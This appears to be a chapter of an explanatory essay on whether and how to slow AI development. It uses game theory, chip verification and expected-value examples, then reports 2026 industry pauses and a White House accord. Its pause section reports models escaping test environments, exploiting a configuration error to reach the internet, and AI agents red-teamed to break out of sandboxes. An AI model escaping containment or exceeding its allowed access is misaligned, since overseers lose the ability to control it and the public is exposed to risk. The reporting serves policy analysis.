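Each side does better by matching the other: building if the other builds, because it then loses 6 instead of 10, and holding back if the other holds back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each hunter is willing to cooperate as long as he expects the others to.

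Whether a side should build depends on the chance of disaster, *p*. A side that builds alone gets 9 − 20*p* on average, which is positive if *p* is below 45 per cent, so below that level it will build whatever the other does. If both build, each gets −1 − 10*p*, which is worse than the −10 from holding back while the other builds only if *p* is above 90 per cent. Above that level, neither should ever build. Grace acknowledges that the numbers are invented. The loss in a real catastrophe would be far greater compared with the cost of building, so holding back would be worthwhile at a much lower probability of disaster.

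The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives a similar example. In it, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if a country rushes ahead alone, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither does. If the country expects its rival to rush, it has a reason to rush first. If it expects the rival to hold back, rushing would raise the chance by 40 percentage points, and winning might not be worth that.

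Carlsmith adds that a player who doesn't believe in the danger will rush whatever anyone else does. The game is a stag hunt only if both governments believe an abstract risk model strongly enough to act on it. An official who has never heard the argument, or who puts the danger at 1 per cent, may see AI as an ordinary race and turn it into one by racing.

### Chips and verification

If two rivals did agree to slow down, each would want to check that the other was keeping its word. Computer chips make this easier. Carlsmith points out that advanced AI depends on huge numbers of specialised chips, and that very few companies are involved in supplying them. ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most cutting-edge chips. Having so few producers could help governments limit who receives the chips, as it helped them phase out CFCs. Inspectors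 could also look for large data centres, which are hard to hide and need a lot of power.

Chips could carry devices that report their location or limit which other chips they can connect to. If a country expelled the inspectors, the others would have to fall back on threats, perhaps of cyberattacks or bombing. Carlsmith suggests that countries could put approved data centres in places that are easy to attack, so that each could stop the other if the agreement collapsed. That arrangement could itself start a war if one side misread the other's actions.

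Better methods are harder to detect than chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. A secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need 3.3 halvings to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because 2^3.3 is about 10. That would take

3.3 × 8 ≈ 26 months.

With a hundredth of the computing power, it would take about four and a half years. Progress might slow during a pause because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but AI systems that do research could speed it up. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of holding back dangerous systems for at least a few years, but probably not for decades.

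To prevent all secret research, governments would have to watch researchers so closely that Carlsmith finds the surveillance itself frightening. He also thinks a pause would be hard to end safely. A country that wanted permission to resume would have to show an international body how its new system worked, and its rivals could learn its secrets from their own nationals on the body's staff. Such inspections are much easier within one country, because a regulator can examine competing companies without belonging to any of them.

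He also worries that one country might use overwhelming military power to enforce restraint on everyone else, or that democracies might slow down and let authoritarian governments catch up. These are arguments about how to design a slowdown as much as whether to have one, but a badly designed slowdown could leave people worse off than no slowdown at all.

### What a year's wait is worth

Even a slowdown that every country obeyed would have a cost, since people would have to wait for the benefits of AI. An example with invented numbers shows when this is worthwhile. A technology yields 10 a year for ten years, but there is a 5 per cent chance that it is dangerous and will cause a loss of 1,000. Going ahead at once is worth, on average,

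10 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 50.

Now suppose that its developers wait a year and study it. They lose one year's yield, leaving 90. If the technology is dangerous, the study reveals this 60 per cent of the time, and they stop. Otherwise they go ahead. There is a 95 per cent chance that the technology is safe and yields 90, and a 2 per cent chance (0.05 × 0.4) that it is dangerous and they miss it. Waiting is worth

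0.95 × 90 + 0.02 × (90 − 1,000) ≈ 67.

So at 5 per cent, waiting is better. The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities. The lowest and highest are the median probabilities of an AI catastrophe that the sceptical and concerned forecasters, respectively, gave in 2023 after two months of discussion.

| Chance that the technology is dangerous | Go ahead now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
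| 0.12% | 99 | 89 |
| 0.5% | 95 | 88 |
| 5% | 50 | 67 |
| 20% | −100 | −1 |

The two choices are equally good when the probability of disaster is about 1.8 per cent. At 20 per cent, the best choice is to give up the technology, which is worth 0. People who agree about the benefits, the size of the disaster and the value of research can therefore still disagree about whether to go ahead, wait or stop, just because they disagree about the probability.

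That probability is the hardest part of a warning to pass on. A listener may call both 0.5 per cent and 5 per cent unlikely, although the first justifies going ahead and the second justifies waiting. A vivid story about a disaster doesn't help her tell them apart, because the story would be the same at either probability.

The example also depends on learning something during the wait. With a 5 per cent chance of danger, waiting is worthwhile only if the study has at least a 22 per cent chance of detecting the danger if it exists. If researchers stopped work for a year and learned nothing, a year's yield would be lost with no benefit.

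The calculation also assumes that nobody else builds the technology first. If a rival is certain to go ahead and would cause the same disaster, waiting is worth only about 37, because the developers' caution no longer prevents the loss. On these numbers, waiting is the better choice unless the chance of such a rival is above 58 per cent. An agreement that made rivals somewhat less likely to race could therefore be useful even if it was unreliable.

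Carlsmith considers a more hopeful view of AI, in which safe superintelligence would end most deaths. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, so a year's delay would mean many preventable deaths. He calculates that waiting would still be worthwhile if each year reduced the chance of catastrophe by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending partly on how much one cares about future generations. He thinks researchers could easily manage that for a few years, but he is less sure about decades. He criticises advocates of a pause who would continue it until somebody proved that AI was safe.

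### The pauses of 2026

Until 2026 this debate was mostly theoretical, because no leading AI company had publicly stopped training its best models over safety. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the industry's mood to a yellow flag in motor racing, which requires drivers to slow down and forbids overtaking. He noted that the companies had no formal agreement, so nothing stopped one of them from pulling ahead.

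He also mentioned "pacing the frontier", an idea that Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, took up the next month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up, partly because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer. He wanted companies to admit outside evaluators, democratic governments and the industry to regulate the pace together, and the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

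OpenAI paused again later in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their enclosures. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and some agents reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked.

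Those 11 days are some evidence that a short wait can reveal real problems. But the tests examined whether agents could get out and didn't show how to make them stop trying. METR and Redwood Research, which also evaluates AI safety, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year and said they had not verified the company's fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

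Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic had decided that it needed better protection against theft and better alignment, meaning that the model's aims match its developers' intentions. The summer's incidents may still have influenced that decision, since they had shown everyone in the industry what poorly secured models could do.

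Six weeks is short compared with any case in the table of restrained technologies. But Amodei calls it very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week wait would use up half of a three-month lead. In the example above, the loss from waiting six weeks would be about 1.2 instead of 10, so at a 5 per cent chance of danger, the wait would be worthwhile if it revealed a real danger one time in 40.

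The delay is also only partial. According to UA.News, Anthropic is continuing smaller research projects, which will make up for some of the lost time. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to move more than 100 others. Amodei describes such measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

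Some critics think this is far too little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic's safety standards are still badly inadequate, and that by racing towards superintelligence it encourages others to race too. Amodei answers that stopping AI is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not get there first.

The pauses may not have been purely a response to danger. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, thinks a slowdown suits the companies because each new model costs much more than the last and investors would like to see profits. Anthropic's shares rose 16 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, though the company also joined a major share index that day. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia,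 rejects the calls to slow down, and his company has an interest in faster development because it sells the chips.

Companies that agree to slow down together may also break competition law, which can treat an agreement between rivals to limit their work as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A law requiring all the companies to slow down would avoid this problem.

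*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for such a law. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test the most advanced models, and regulators could block a training run or release that was too dangerous. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to help build its successor, except for safety work. Amodei would rather limit capability than computing power, but he would leave the exact thresholds to an expert agency. On the same day, OpenAI proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence and raising that limit as safety methods improved. It did not say what role governments should play or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

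### The White House accord

The American government has so far preferred to rely on companies' promises. On 29 September, Trump and executives of six companies signed a one-page accord on AI safety. According to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent outside evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord has no penalties or supervising agency, and it doesn't specify what the evaluators must test.

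The accord doesn't require any company to slow down. It might still make a later slowdown easier, because outside evaluators could find dangers that a company had missed or kept quiet about. But a company that disliked their findings could keep training without breaking any law.

After meeting administration officials on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim to" have their board committees meet by that date. Anthropic's delay may be over by then, since Amodei has said only that it will last until January, or longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress.

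The administration is preparing a report on the risks and opportunities of AI, due around the start of February. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the group writing it, the Super Intelligence Force, must coordinate federal policy and ensure that America continues to lead the world in AI. Its members will therefore have to consider the technology's dangers while working to keep the country ahead.
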